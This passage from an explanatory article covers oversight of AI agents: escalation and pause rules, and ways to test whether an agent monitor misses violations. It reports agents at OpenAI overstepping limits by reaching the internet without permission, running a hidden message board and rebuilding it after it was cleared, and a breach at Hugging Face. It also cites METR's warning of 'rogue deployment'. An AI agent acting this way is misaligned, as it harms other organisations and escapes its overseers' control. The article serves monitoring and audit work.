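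These were experienced researchers looking for errors, with direct help from OpenAI's staff. A compliance team that receives a weekly summary from its monitor would probably catch fewer errors. The team can make checking easier by requiring each alert to cite the exact steps that support it, so a reviewer can confirm the tool call and the rule without reading the whole run. Runs that the monitor clears produce no alerts, so this requirement doesn't help the team check them.

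### Who can stop a run

An alert is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to act. According to OpenAI, in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. When agents overloaded the shared software service in early July, the people leading the response did not know how important the board was. They had the service rebuilt, which cleared the board as a side effect, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

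Better detection would not have solved this part of the problem, since people had already seen the behaviour. OpenAI has responded with clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If $t_e$ is the minute at which staff receive alert $e$, the rule is:

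$$\forall e\ \exists t\in[t_e,t_e+30]:\ \mathrm{falseAlarm}(e,t)\vee\mathrm{paused}(e,t)$$

Software can enforce this deadline by pausing the run when the time is up, but it cannot enforce the 24-hour deadline for replies. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. The weak point is $\mathrm{falseAlarm}$, because a tired engineer can dismiss an alert as easily as a programmer can approve a command. Reid and colleagues say deployers should expect failures such as oversight becoming saturated faster than people can intervene.

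Thirty minutes may also be too long. An agent can send thousands of messages in that time, and a payment agent could empty an account. For actions that are hard to reverse, pausing the run first and investigating afterwards would make more sense, though it would cause more interruptions. OpenAI reports that it made the first version of its July safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary pauses, but it has not published a false positive rate.

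Responsibility is even less clear when an agent affects another organisation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to start its own investigation. Hugging Face could see the damage but had to rely on OpenAI to switch off the agents, and OpenAI did not yet know what they had done. A deployer whose agents contact other companies should at least give those companies a way to report problems to someone who can stop the agents.

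### Ways to check the monitor

The research agenda that followed Singapore's scientific exchange in May 2026 prioritises methods to verify oversight that developers have handed to AI systems. It observes that nobody has verified whether the overseeing models are aligned, and warns that delegation can erode a company's understanding of how its own risk controls work. Its suggestions for research include combining people with weaker but more trusted models, and estimating how likely a set of safeguards is to work together. These are research goals, and a deployer cannot yet buy a finished method. A deployer can begin in four practical ways.

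The most direct is to plant violations in recorded traces and count how many the monitor flags. Unlike a human reviewer, a monitor does not get tired or resent the test, so a company can plant hundreds. If it plants 300 independent cases and the monitor catches them all, the true miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 1%, because a monitor that missed 1% would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect score:

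$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

OpenAI built its tests from real incidents and found that improvement on them led to safer behaviour in actual use, which makes such cases more convincing than invented ones. But the tests cover only failures that somebody has noticed, so the results may not hold for other kinds. A company can widen the range by asking testers to search for violations that the monitor misses. METR's *Featured Research* lists a similar project from March 2026, in which METR red-teamed Anthropic's internal agent monitoring.

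A second model, preferably from another developer, can read the same traces. Besides catching more violations, it gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose people confirm 80 violations flagged by the first model and 60 flagged by the second, with 48 flagged by both. The second model found 60% of the first model's cases. If it finds 60% of all violations, there are 100 in total:

$$\hat N=\frac{80\times60}{48}=100$$

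Together the models found 92 violations, so they missed an estimated 8. This estimate assumes that the models' errors are independent. If they tend to catch the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones, the true number missed is higher than 8. The estimate is more useful as a lower limit on missed violations than as a measure of safety.

People can also review a sample of runs. The sample has to include runs that the monitor cleared, since reading only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but no misses. For rare violations, a purely random sample achieves little. If one cleared run in 10,000 contains a missed violation, a reviewer who reads 300 of them has about a 3% chance of finding one:

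$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{300}\approx 0.03$$

A company does better to take more of its sample from runs with access to payments or credentials, unusually long runs, and cases where two models disagree. A small random sample is still worth keeping, because the company may be wrong about where the risk is, as OpenAI was about its isolated tests.

The last option is an outside audit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge. This conclusion was published in May, about two months before the break-in. It was a warning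 rather than a prediction, and the companies' own monitoring figures had provided no such warning.

Outside auditors also have limits. The Hugging Face investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. They could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies worked. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that in some judgements during editing it was influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators, although it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for deeper inquiries, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies address the cause.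 These inquiries could take weeks or months.

An ordinary deployer does not need an audit on that scale, and usually has no access to the model's training. It can let an outside auditor choose and plant the test violations, sample the runs the monitor cleared, and report the results to someone other than the team that operates the monitor. The contract should state which traces the auditor may read and whether the company can remove anything from the findings.
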